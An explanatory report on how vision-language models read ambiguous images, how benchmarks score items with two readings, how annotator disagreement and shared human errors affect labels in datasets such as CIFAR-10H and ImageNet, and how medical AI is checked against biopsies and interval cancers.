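A VLM answers in its own words, so it could mention both readings of an image. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024), the first large test, covered twelve models and 29 bistable images and found that models mostly favoured one reading. Changes in brightness and tint had little effect on most models' preferences, while rotation and prompt wording had more. Most models kept similar preferences even when the brightness or tint change was so strong that it left a single flat colour. Because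 the picture was no longer visible, those preferences must have come from somewhere else, most likely the language model.

The models' preferences matched people's first impressions poorly, but those impressions came from only three students. A comparison with an older study is more convincing. Its 70 participants saw eight versions of the Rubin vase, which can look like a vase or two facing profiles, and they favoured the vase in some versions. The models showed no preference for the vase in those versions.

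Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, looked more closely at five models from the open LLaVA family. (MLLM, short for multimodal large language model, here means the same as VLM.) The models favoured "duck" for the upright duck-rabbit but "rabbit" after a slight rotation. Because the models might have memorised the famous drawing, the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like one animal upright and the other when turned 90 degrees. For 37 to 44 of these, depending on the model, the answer switched at some angle in between.

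Hints such as "It's Easter" also pushed the models towards "rabbit". The same hints had almost no effect on pictures that showed only a duck, so the models weren't simply repeating the hint.

The prompt asked for *every* animal in the image. On the new pictures, at angles where the two readings were about equally likely, the model reported in most detail gave only about 10% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. It gave such answers at least 98% on control images with a duck and a rabbit side by side. The models could list two animals, but they treated the ambiguous figure as one. When asked how many objects it contained, they answered "1". This is arguably correct, and a person who sees only one animal at a time might say the same.

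Sometimes a model names neither reading. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) collected 40 descriptions of each of 83 bistable images from one LLaVA model. The model strongly favoured one reading for 38 of the images. For ten others, it almost never gave either. It described a Necker cube, a wire outline that can be seen from above or from below, as a drawing of a wireframe cube all 40 times. When Agate asked which of the two readings each image showed, the model chose one for all ten, splitting about evenly on the three Necker cubes and favouring one side on the other seven. On those seven images, a multiple-choice benchmark would record a preference that did not appear in the model's own descriptions.

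Agate also looked for signs of both readings in the part of the model that processes the image, and found them for 50 of 69 images. The test was lenient because it counted a reading as present if its features were more active than in the median ordinary picture of the *other* reading, and about half of those ordinary pictures would pass too. All 12 duck-rabbits passed, which is harder to attribute to chance, although they are versions of much the same drawing.

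All of these models are small, and some date from 2023. Nobody seems to have published a test of the leading models on bistable figures. The nearest evidence is in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), which reports tests on anomalous and inherently ambiguous images. Newer and larger models performed better than older ones, but they still tended to answer as instructed and often replied confidently to unclear pictures.

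A leading model may have memorised the duck-rabbit, so a useful test would need new bistable pictures and look-alikes with only one reading, such as Ullman's ordinary duck.

### A dress with known colours

In February 2015, a woman sent her daughter a photograph of a dress she planned to wear to the daughter's wedding. The dress was blue with black lace, but the daughter saw it as white with gold lace. The picture spread online, and millions of people argued about it.

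In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to describe the dress's colours in their own words. Of these, 57% said blue and black, 30% said white and gold, and 11% said blue and brown. People probably disagreed because the lighting in the photograph is unclear. Someone who unconsciously assumes bluish light discounts the blue and sees white fabric, while someone who assumes yellowish light sees blue. When the researchers placed the dress in a scene with obvious lighting, most people reported the colours expected under that lighting.

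The dress can switch between readings, much as the duck-rabbit does. Of the people who had seen the photograph before the survey, 45% said its colours had switched for them at some point. But the photograph, unlike the drawing, shows a real object that can be measured. *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress* (Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner, 2017) describes measurements of the same model of dress from the retailer. The fabric was bluish both in reality and in the photograph, but the lace was black in reality and brownish in the photograph.

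There are therefore two physically correct answers, since the dress is blue and black but the pixels are blue and brown. The 11% who answered "blue and brown" described the image file more accurately than the majority did. "White and gold" describes how the dress looks to many people, but it is false of both the dress and the pixels.

The majority happened to be right about the dress in this survey, but another group of annotators could have produced a different label. In *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, 40% of 52 observers saw white and gold and 29% saw blue and black, while in *Individual Differences in Colour Perception*, 20% saw white and gold. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that larger versions of the picture produced more white-and-gold answers. Asking people to choose between colour names can also hide part of the disagreement. When Gegenfurtner, Bloj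 and Toscani (2015) had people match the colours instead, in *The many colours of 'the dress'*, the matches formed a continuum.

Asking people what is true, as well as what they see, gives a very different vote. Karlsson and Allwood (2016), in *What Is the Correct Answer about The Dress' Colors?*, put both questions to 186 people:

| Answer | What they saw | What they thought was correct |
|---|---|---|
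| Blue and black | 80 | 78 |
| White and gold | 78 | 23 |
| Other | 28 | 9 |
| There is no correct answer | Not offered | 76 |

Answers went from an almost even split to more than three to one in favour of the correct colours, blue and black. The improvement probably came from the news rather than the picture. Of the 66 people who saw white and gold and already knew the photograph, 28 named blue and black as correct. All 33 people who were new to it either named the colours they saw or said that there was no correct answer.

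When people split evenly between two answers, both may be valid, or many people may be wrong. More elaborate measures of disagreement have the same limitation. In *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images*, Wang, Bylinskii and colleagues (2020) measured ambiguity by how much people's descriptions of a picture varied. They acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish a confusing picture ("either a horse or a chair") from a picture of a chair made to look like a horse, or of a horse standing next to a chair.

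Recording why answers differ is useful. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Each question has ten answers and notes on likely reasons for disagreement, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous question. Such notes would help with the horse and the chair, but less with the dress, because someone who plainly sees white fabric has no reason to report a problem.

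The disagreement over the dress was a useful warning because it led people to find out what colour the dress was. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis* points out that ordinary colour illusions deceive different people in the same way, so when annotators all misjudge the checker shadow, no disagreement reveals the error.

### How to score an item with two readings

Suppose 60% of people call a figure a duck and 40% call it a rabbit. A benchmark could accept either answer, require both, compare the model's answers with the human proportions, or drop the item. The table shows how three models would score if each answered many times. When the benchmark compares answers with the human proportions, the score is the overlap between the model's shares and the human shares, and a reply that names both animals counts half towards each.

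| Scoring rule | Always "duck" | "Duck" 60% of the time, "rabbit" 40% | Always "a duck or a rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept either | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Require both | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Match people | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Drop the item | No score | No score | No score |

Accepting either answer is fair when a model was asked only what the picture shows. The benchmark would still mark "cat" wrong, but it wouldn't test whether a model can find the second reading. It also needs a way to choose which answers to accept, and a survey can leave out a correct one. If the benchmark accepted every answer given by at least 30% of people, Lafer-Sousa's survey would make "white and gold" correct for the dress and "blue and brown" wrong, even though the pixels are blue and brown.

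A benchmark can test directly whether a model sees the second reading by requiring both answers. BLNL's *AmbiBench Metadata* lists reference answers such as "duck; rabbit" for AmbiBench, a benchmark of ambiguous images. Requiring both is fair only if the question asks for every reading, since most people would name one animal if asked what they see. It also rewards a model that offers two readings for everything, so the benchmark needs pictures with only one reading, where a second answer loses points.

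Scoring a model on how closely its answers match the human proportions, which a dataset can store as a soft label, rewards it for predicting people's answers. This suits a designer who wants to know how customers will see a product photograph, but it is a poor aim when the question has a correct answer. A model that always correctly called the dress blue and black would overlap with Lafer-Sousa's respondents by only 57%, while a model that gave the false answer 30% of the time could score 100%.

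A single reply doesn't show how often a model would give each reading, so the tester must use the model's probabilities or ask repeatedly. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that repeated answers can vary too little when a model is overconfident about an ambiguous picture. They instead make small changes to the image, keep the question fixed and measure how much the answers vary.

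Dropping the item avoids marking valid answers wrong, and it is reasonable when nobody can establish what the picture shows. But a rule that drops every item on which annotators disagree would remove the dress photo, which has a known answer, and keep the checker shadow image with whatever wrong label the annotators agreed on.

For a figure like the duck-rabbit, it seems best to ask for all readings and require both, provided that the test also includes pictures with only one reading. For a photograph like the dress, as for the altered animal photographs, the question should specify whether it is about the object, the pixels or the appearance. None of the four rules clearly covers a model that asks what the user means. *AmbiSteer* (2026) treats clarifying questions and lists of candidates as two good responses to an ambiguous question, but a scorer that looks only for "duck" or "rabbit" would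 give a clarifying question no credit.

The original photograph of the dress would now be a poor test of vision, because a model can answer "blue and black" from memory, as many of Karlsson and Allwood's participants probably did. A test would need new photographs of other clothes in ambiguous lighting, with their actual colours recorded at the time. For some of those photographs, the best answer from the image alone may be that the lighting makes it impossible to tell.

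## Datasets that keep the disagreement among annotators

A benchmark that stores one label per image records a 51–0 vote and a 26–25 vote the same way. Some datasets instead keep the vote shares as soft labels. This is clearly an improvement for an image with two valid readings, but when an image misleads every annotator, the soft label contains the same wrong answer as an ordinary label.

### Fifty judgements per photograph

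The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). It uses the 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck, with no time limit. After the researchers excluded 14 people who did badly on obvious images, 511,400 judgements remained, or about 51 per photograph.

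CIFAR-10 was chosen partly because its photographs are small and low-resolution, and people rarely disagree about larger, sharper ones. Even so, about 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the uncertainty. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the annotators' most common vote differs from the official label on only 0.8% of all the photographs.

Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of image-recognition network, once with the official labels and once with the human distributions as targets. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet pictures that stretched the categories, such as a zebra counted as a horse. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. That may matter more in practice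 than a point or two of accuracy, because a user can act on a warning that an answer is doubtful.

The gain in robustness was more limited than the title suggests. Training on the votes made five of the eight networks more accurate under a one-step adversarial attack, and one network's accuracy rose from 24% to 35%. Two others became slightly less accurate. A stronger attack that repeats the step many times reduced accuracy to 0% after training on ordinary labels and 1% after training on the votes.

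Few projects can afford 50 votes per image. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared two ways of training on fewer votes. A developer can give the network the vote shares directly, or draw one vote per image at random on each pass through the data. With the second method, a photograph with a 60/40 split between "cat" and "dog" is labelled a cat in about 60% of the passes. On average, both methods push the network towards the same target.

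With all the votes available, training on vote shares and training on randomly drawn votes predicted people's votes equally well, and both did much better than training on the majority label. With 5 to 50 votes per photograph, random draws gave slightly better predictions, but the evidence for this advantage is thin. Each setting had only five training runs, and no single comparison stays significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Training on vote shares also gave worse predictions with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance variation was about as large as the difference between the methods.

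### Scoring a model against the votes

To score a model against a soft label, researchers usually use cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(c) × ln q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of annotators who chose category c, q(c) is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all categories. A lower loss is better. The table applies the formula to an ambiguous photograph and an illusion.

| Annotators' votes | Model's probabilities | Loss |
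|---|---|---|
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.67 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 99% cat, 1% dog | 1.85 |
| Illusion: 100% for the wrong answer | 99% wrong answer, 1% true answer | 0.01 |
| Illusion: 100% for the wrong answer | 1% wrong answer, 99% true answer | 4.61 |
| Illusion: 90% for the wrong answer, 10% for the true one | 1% wrong answer, 99% true answer | 4.15 |

The first two models would score the same on ordinary accuracy, because "cat" is the top answer of both, but their cross-entropy differs. The lowest possible loss on that photograph is 0.67, and the overconfident model's loss is about 1.2 higher.

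On the illusion, the model that shares the human error has almost no loss, while the model that gives the true answer has a loss of 4.6. That loss grows with the model's confidence in the true answer, reaching 6.9 at 99.9%. Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong label lowers a correct model's score by one image at most, so a unanimous error can do more damage under cross-entropy. Keeping the votes of a few dissenters helps very little. In the last row, a model would get the lowest loss by giving the true answer a probability of only 10%.

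Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, use the votes differently. They keep the majority label but make a mistake cost more when the vote was clearer. For a yes/no question, the cost of a mistake is

cost = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

One metric adds up the penalties for a model's mistakes and divides by the total penalty for getting everything wrong. A model that sorted online comments into toxic and harmless had an error rate of 5.3% but received only 1.8% of the possible penalty, because its errors were mostly on comments that people disagreed about, which carry smaller penalties. A model for detecting injuries in barn-camera pictures of turkeys had an error rate of 6.7% and received 4.2% of the possible penalty.

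The reasoning is sensible for ambiguous items. If annotators split 6–4 over whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible. But the penalty is 2.40 for contradicting a 10–0 vote and 0.34 for contradicting a 6–4 vote, so a model that correctly contradicts a unanimous illusion is penalized about seven times as much as one that errs on a disputed item. Like cross-entropy, this measure treats agreement as a sign that the label is right. Disagreement can help identify ambiguous items, but not errors that every annotator makes.

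### Disagreement as noise

There are three main views of what disagreement means. On the oldest, each item has one true label and the differences between annotators are noise to remove. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the true labels and the reliability of each annotator together. It works as follows:

1. Start with the vote shares as provisional probabilities for each image's true label.
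2. Treat those probabilities as correct. Estimate how common each label is, and how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular label is true.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for every image. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by each annotator's rate of giving the answer they gave if that label were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

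An annotator who often contradicts the others without good reason gets a low reliability estimate, so their votes count for less. This can work much better than a simple majority vote when some annotators are careless. But step 3 multiplies the annotators' rates together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label.

Suppose five people look at 100 drawings of two lines and say whether the lines are the same length or different. The lines are the same length in 45 ordinary drawings and different in another 45. Each person answers correctly for 90% of these 90 drawings. The other ten drawings are illusions in which the lines are the same length, but all five people answer "different".

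The method classifies about 55 drawings as "different" instead of 45. It counts the ten illusions as successes for everyone, so it estimates that each person is 91% accurate, but the true figure is 81%. It also estimates that each person answers "different" for about 92% of the drawings in which the lines really differ and about 10% of those in which they don't. Each vote for "different" therefore multiplies the odds that the lines differ by about nine. After five such votes on an illusion, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are about 80,000 to 1.

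The real odds are much lower. About 27 drawings whose lines differ in length get five votes for "different", and so do the ten illusions. The odds that a drawing with a unanimous "different" vote has lines of different lengths are therefore less than 3 to 1. Knowing each person's true error rates wouldn't fix this, because the method would still treat the five votes as independent evidence and calculate odds of nearly 400 to 1.

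Now suppose the fifth person uses a ruler and is always right. This person contradicts the other four on the ten illusions, so the method estimates their accuracy at 90%, below the 91% it gives the others. It still puts the odds on each illusion at about 1,600 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

### Disagreement as signal, or as the truth

Others hold that disagreement carries useful information. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cite Aroyo and Welty (2015) and Plank (2022) as arguing that it can reflect ambiguity, subjectivity or several plausible interpretations. According to Kang and Mussmann, Plank wants researchers to keep this variation at every stage of machine learning. In an earlier study of part-of-speech labeling, Plank and colleagues found that many disagreements were systematic and had linguistic reasons, so removing them would discard real information about language.

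In the position paper *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026; first posted November 2025) argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the ground truth and there is no single correct answer. They compared training on vote shares with training on majority labels, using three datasets: one about politeness, one about whether one sentence follows from another, and one of 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many disputed ones.

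Training on the annotators' vote shares brought the models' probabilities closer to the human votes in all three datasets, by 32% on average. The models' uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely. Accuracy improved on the sentence task, from 51.8% to 55.3%, but not on politeness or the photographs.

The closer match to human votes only weakly supports the larger claim, because a model trained to predict votes should be better at predicting them, whether or not they are right. The results do show that this training needn't reduce accuracy, which is a good practical reason to use it.

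The claim is most convincing for politeness. If half of a representative group finds a message rude, there may be no further fact about whether it is "really" rude. But an animal in a photo was presumably either a cat or a dog, even if the photo is ambiguous enough that, as Singh and colleagues say, either label might be reasonable.

A 60/40 split in favor of "cat" could still be the best available answer for a blurred photograph, but only if about 60% of the photographs with that split show cats. Testing this would require photographs of animals that somebody had identified independently. The dress photograph gives reason for doubt because different surveys about it produced very different vote shares.

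Singh and colleagues use the word "legitimately" to restrict their claim to genuine ambiguity, but, as with the dress, the votes alone aren't enough to tell which disagreements qualify. It seems reasonable to treat disagreement as noise when someone misclicks on a clear picture, as a signal when the picture is unclear, and as the truth when the question is about opinion, though none of these three positions helps with an image on which everyone agrees.

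### What relabelling has found

Researchers have relabelled ImageNet several times. In 2020, Beyer and colleagues asked people to accept or reject classes that a set of models had proposed for each of its 50,000 validation images. This could miss errors when no model proposed the right class. Shankar and colleagues relabelled part of the set the same year and allowed several correct answers per image. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes that the best models still made and, according to Guo, found that roughly half were not genuine mistakes.

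*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough attempt so far to relabel ImageNet images. Starting from scratch, the researchers trained seven annotators, had them study groups of similar classes, and asked them to draw a box around every relevant object that stood out. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the project, which covered 625 classes. In that stage, about 40% of the images had several labels.

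These figures depend partly on how closely annotators look. The annotators first tried to label every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues then limited the task to what a person notices on first viewing. Earlier relabelling efforts had found that between 11% and 22% of images had several labels.

The relabellings also differ on which original labels are wrong. Guo compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most ImageNet labels are right. According to the new labels, 11.1% of the originals are wrong, compared with 15.7% according to the older ones. At those rates, the two sets would agree on about 77% of the images even if they were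 unrelated. κ, calculated with the same formula as error consistency, is only about 0.4.

Even so, the new labels roughly show how much errors in the old ones distort scores. The median ImageNet classifier in Guo's study repeated the original label on about 47% of the images where that label was wrong. With 11.1% of labels wrong, such a model has wrong answers marked correct on about 5% of the whole set. These models learned from training labels collected in much the same way, so they may have picked up ImageNet's labelling patterns without perceiving images as people do.

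The effect can reverse the ranking of two models. Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, a strong model trained on ImageNet's labels, with GPT-5.4, a general model that takes images and text. The table shows both models' accuracy against the new labels on images with a single correct label.

| Images | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| New label agrees with the original (28,685 images) | 96.9% | 80.9% |
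| New label contradicts the original (2,763 images) | 35.6% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 scores much higher than GPT-5.4 where the original label was right, but GPT-5.4 scores higher where that label was wrong. However, the annotators could see suggestions from other models, which may have biased the new labels towards the outputs of such models.

Extra votes are sometimes useless, as one corrected image shows. ImageNet labeled a snake a Saharan horned viper, but the new label is "sidewinder". The two species evolved separately but look almost identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite an earlier study in which one expert label beat the average of ten crowd labels for closely related categories.

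### Eleven or more votes for each object

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabeled four image datasets used to test object detection, the task of finding every object in a picture, drawing a box around it and naming it. At least 11 people voted on the class of each box. Disputed boxes got more votes, and a few got 44.

Under 1% of the boxes in each dataset ended in a tie. The highest share was 0.62%, in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The low rate of ties doesn't mean that nearly all the objects were clear, because eleven votes can't split evenly between two labels such as "car" and "van". A 6–5 vote produces a winner even though the annotators were almost evenly divided.

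The votes also can't show disagreement about an object that nobody marked. Experts found that 6.1% of visible objects were still missing from the new COCO labels after three people in turn had looked for objects of each class. In the original labels, 13.1% were missing.

For objects that got a box, the extra votes had no clear effect on how often the class was wrong. Expert reviewers judged the class to be wrong for 3.0% to 4.4% of objects in the new labels, depending on the dataset, and for 1.4% to 3.9% in the original ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and the samples were small. Still, if the original errors had mostly been random slips, 11 votes should have removed nearly all of them.

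Penquitt and colleagues measured one likely reason annotators make the same errors. The voting screen suggested a class for each box, and people tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure. For comparison, the researchers collected a smaller set of votes without suggestions. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class's share of the vote was 16.8 percentage points higher when annotators could see the suggestion. A statistical correction reduced this difference to 7.2 points. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the suggestion made little difference.

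Every annotator saw the same suggestion, so they shared a bias that the Dawid–Skene method can't handle. The bias shows up only in a comparison with people who worked under different conditions.

### How to find an error that nobody disputes

People might hesitate over a misleading image even when they all give the same answer, so response times might help identify such images. Penquitt and colleagues found that boxes with only 11 votes took about 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per vote on average, while those with 22 votes took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference to ambiguous boxes being harder to judge. However, the second round of voting also showed the classes in random order, which could have slowed people down by itself.

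These boxes were ambiguous, and it matters more whether people slow down when they are confidently wrong. In the experiments with adversarial images, people did not reliably hesitate when an altered picture was influencing them, so there is little reason to expect that they would. A quick response is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, though a slow one might be a good reason to check the image.

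Longer viewing is more promising for photographs. Students who had time to study misleading photographs and knew they were illusions got nearly all of them right. A dataset builder could show a sample of images briefly to one group and at length to another, then check any image whose most common answer differs between the groups. This would flag the van with a car painted on its side, but not a drawn illusion such as the Müller-Lyer lines.

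Measuring a drawn figure shows whether the annotators judged it correctly, and it takes almost no effort. For a photograph, the equivalent is to find out where the picture came from, as Volkov and colleagues did with the snake. Both methods can correct a unanimous error because they use information the annotators didn't have. Tracing every photograph in a large dataset would take a great deal of work, however, so the dataset's builder needs a way to choose which ones to check.

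Models that disagree with the label can help choose which images an expert should review. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found 1,892 images, less than 4% of the validation set, for which none of them predicted the label. The label was wrong on 61% of these images, compared with 11.1% overall. For 71% of them, at least one model named something that the new annotators also found in the picture.

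If reviewers checked just the images where every model disagreed with the label, they would find only about a fifth of the wrong labels. If they checked every image where a single ResNet-50 classifier disagreed with the label, they would find about 63%, but they would have to review a quarter of the dataset. For the other 37%, the classifier's answer matched the wrong label, so it gave no reason to check.

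Newer models may disagree with annotators in more useful ways, since these models also learned from other sources. Kisel and colleagues report that on a set of challenging images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Rechecking those images was therefore worthwhile, although the model was apparently wrong in the other half. The annotators might also have accepted plausible suggestions too easily, as they sometimes did with the kitchen objects.

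Two models can both miss a wrong label. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to look for wrong labels and counted an image as mislabeled only if both flagged it. On ImageNet images that many classifiers had got wrong, this method found 68% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because older classifiers failed on them, a human annotator who saw no model answers judged 14 of 140 labels to be wrong. The two models jointly flagged only one of those 14. The annotator may have been mistaken about some of them, but agreement between models and labels doesn't prove that the labels are right.

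A dataset that keeps each annotator's answer can speed up the search for shared human errors. VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, has ten human answers for each question. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the annotators gave it, which was true of 19% of the questions in a large sample. Among the questions that all six tested models got wrong, 66% had a disputed answer. Many of these questions are probably just ambiguous. The remaining third are better places to look for a shared human error, because at least half of the annotators gave the official answer and none of the models did. Some of these will be hard questions that people answered correctly.

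The reviewer's method matters as much as the choice of images. In Guo's tests on CIFAR-10, one of the strictest filters left only 13 photographs, and the official label was judged wrong on seven of them because it differed from the most common human vote in CIFAR-10H. If the crowd and the official label were both wrong in the same way about one of the other six, the test would have counted the label as correct. A reviewer who looked at the same 32-pixel picture might well make the same mistake. To do better, the reviewer would need the original photograph, a measurement or, for a medical scan, something like a biopsy.

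## Medical scans checked against biopsies and later illness

A biopsy is a useful check on a scan because its result doesn't depend on how the scan looks, so it can show that every expert who read the scan was wrong.

Experts can miss things in plain sight. Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 24 could see it when the researchers showed them the picture afterwards.

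Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, the failure to notice something visible while concentrating on another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) also reviews experiments in which the unexpected object was a finding that matters to the patient, such as a large breast mass.

If each member of a panel had the same five-in-six chance of missing the gorilla, a panel of five would vote about 96% of the time that the scan contained nothing unusual. Drew and colleagues knew the gorilla was there only because they had inserted it. For a real tumour, the evidence has to come from the patient's body, through a biopsy or later illness.

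### A panel's vote or a biopsy

In medicine, the *reference standard* is the test or outcome that researchers treat as the truth when they check a diagnosis. For an AI system that reads scans, it is usually either the opinion of an expert panel or a combination of biopsies and later illness.

Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging*, tested a model that detects torn ligaments and other knee injuries. They took the majority vote of three specialist radiologists as the correct answer for each test scan. A panel is quick and can give an answer for every scan, including those of healthy people. But if all three radiologists miss a tear that is hard to see, a model that also misses it is marked correct.

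After a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue sample under a microscope. Pathologists make mistakes too, but there is little reason to expect the same ones that a radiologist makes when looking at an X-ray. But doctors mainly biopsy people whose scans look suspicious, so the radiologists whose judgement is in question help decide which cases get an independent check.

### How selective biopsy hides an error

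Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and 100 of them have a tumour. Eighty of the tumours look typical, and the other 20 are of a faint kind that the radiologists miss. The radiologists recall 300 women, 80 with a tumour and 220 without, and only these women have a biopsy.

Researchers later run two AI models on the stored mammograms. Model A makes the same error as the radiologists and flags the same 300 women. Model B flags those 300 and also the 20 women with faint tumours. Suppose also that 12 of the 20 faint tumours cause symptoms within two years, and biopsies then confirm them.

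| What counts as the truth | Known tumours | Model A finds | Model B finds | Model B's apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies of the 300 recalled women | 80 | 80 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 240 |
| Biopsies plus two years of follow-up | 92 | 80 (87%) | 92 (100%) | 228 |
| Every tumour | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 (100%) | 220 |

Model A has 220 false alarms whichever standard the researchers use. It looks perfect when they use biopsies alone, and Model B looks slightly worse because its 20 extra discoveries count as false alarms. Testing on a million women instead of 10,000 would give the same percentages.

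Follow-up corrects part of the error, but eight tumours are still missing from the records after two years. Taking biopsies from women with normal mammograms isn't realistic, because only one in 485 of these women has a tumour and a doctor wouldn't know where to put the needle.

### Tumours that appear between screenings

Breast screening programmes already use follow-up to look for their own mistakes. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening mammogram and before the next scheduled one. In *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, Houssami and Hunter (2017) report 8 to 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings in most of the two-yearly programmes they reviewed. These made up roughly 17% to 30% of all breast cancers in the women who attended.

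An interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone misread the mammogram, since the tumour may have been too small to see or may not have existed yet. To find out, radiologists go back to the old mammogram. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021) describes a typical procedure. Two radiologists first looked at the screening mammogram alone, and only then at the later one that showed the cancer. They sorted the cases into three groups:

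- *true negative*, if the tumour wasn't visible at screening
- *minimal signs*, if something was visible in hindsight but was too subtle to count as missed
- *false negative*, if the original readers had missed or misinterpreted a visible tumour.

Some reviews add a fourth group, *occult* tumours. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* defines these as tumours that don't show on a mammogram even at diagnosis, when the patient already has symptoms. Houssami and Hunter report that 48% of that study's 1,012 cases were true interval cancers, 23% were false negatives, 17% had minimal signs and 11% were occult.

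Across studies, reviewers classify about 20% to 25% of interval cancers as missed. The figure depends on what the reviewers know. In a pilot study that Houssami and Hunter cite, reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers found signs of cancer more often than reviewers who saw the same mammograms during their routine work. The informed reviewers may have seen faint shadows only because they knew a tumour was there, and the others may have overlooked real signs, as the original readers had.

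These reviews also depend on a panel's judgment. A biopsy establishes that the woman had cancer, but radiologists decide whether it was visible at screening. In an Italian study of 130 interval cancers, three experts read the earlier screening mammograms mixed with normal ones. The study classed a cancer as missed if at least two experts would have recalled the woman, and as a true interval cancer if none would have.

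*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a similar rule in a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a technique that images the breast in thin slices. Five radiologists read 110 screening examinations of women who later had a cancer diagnosis. If all five saw nothing, the examination counted as a true negative and the panel didn't look at it again. This happened in 53 cases. If five readers each had a five-in-six chance of missing the gorilla, all five would miss it 40% of the time, and it would count as invisible under this rule.

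The rule is fair to the original readers, because it would be harsh to blame someone for missing what five colleagues also missed. It is less suitable for testing AI, because a model might detect something none of the five could see.

*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) compares radiologists' reviews with an AI model's marks on 46 interval cancers. The radiologists classed eight as false negatives, 19 as true negatives, and the rest as showing minimal signs. The model had marked the correct place in 16 cases and the wrong place in another 11. If a test counted any suspicious score as a success, it would credit the model with 27 cancers instead of 16. A radiologist following up one of the 11 misplaced marks would have examined healthy tissue, so a test should check the location as well as the score.

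### Does the AI miss the same tumours?

AI models for mammography find most of the cancers that radiologists find, but a much smaller share of the ones that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of a commercial model that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, the figure barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

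That could mean most of the remaining interval cancers left no trace on the mammogram, in which case neither the model nor the radiologists made an error. Or the model may have learned mainly from tumours that radiologists had noticed, so further training made it better at finding similar ones. Only the second explanation involves a shared error, and we can't tell the two apart from these percentages.

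Still, the model gave high scores to 45% of interval cancers, so it often flagged mammograms that radiologists had cleared. Such disagreement can prompt radiologists to look again years before the cancer would otherwise be found, though they would also have to review the model's false alarms.

### An early test with years of follow-up

The best-known early comparison of AI with radiologists used biopsies and follow-up as its reference standard. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) tested a Google system on old mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. A case counted as cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in Britain or 27 months in the United States, which was long enough to include the next routine screening.

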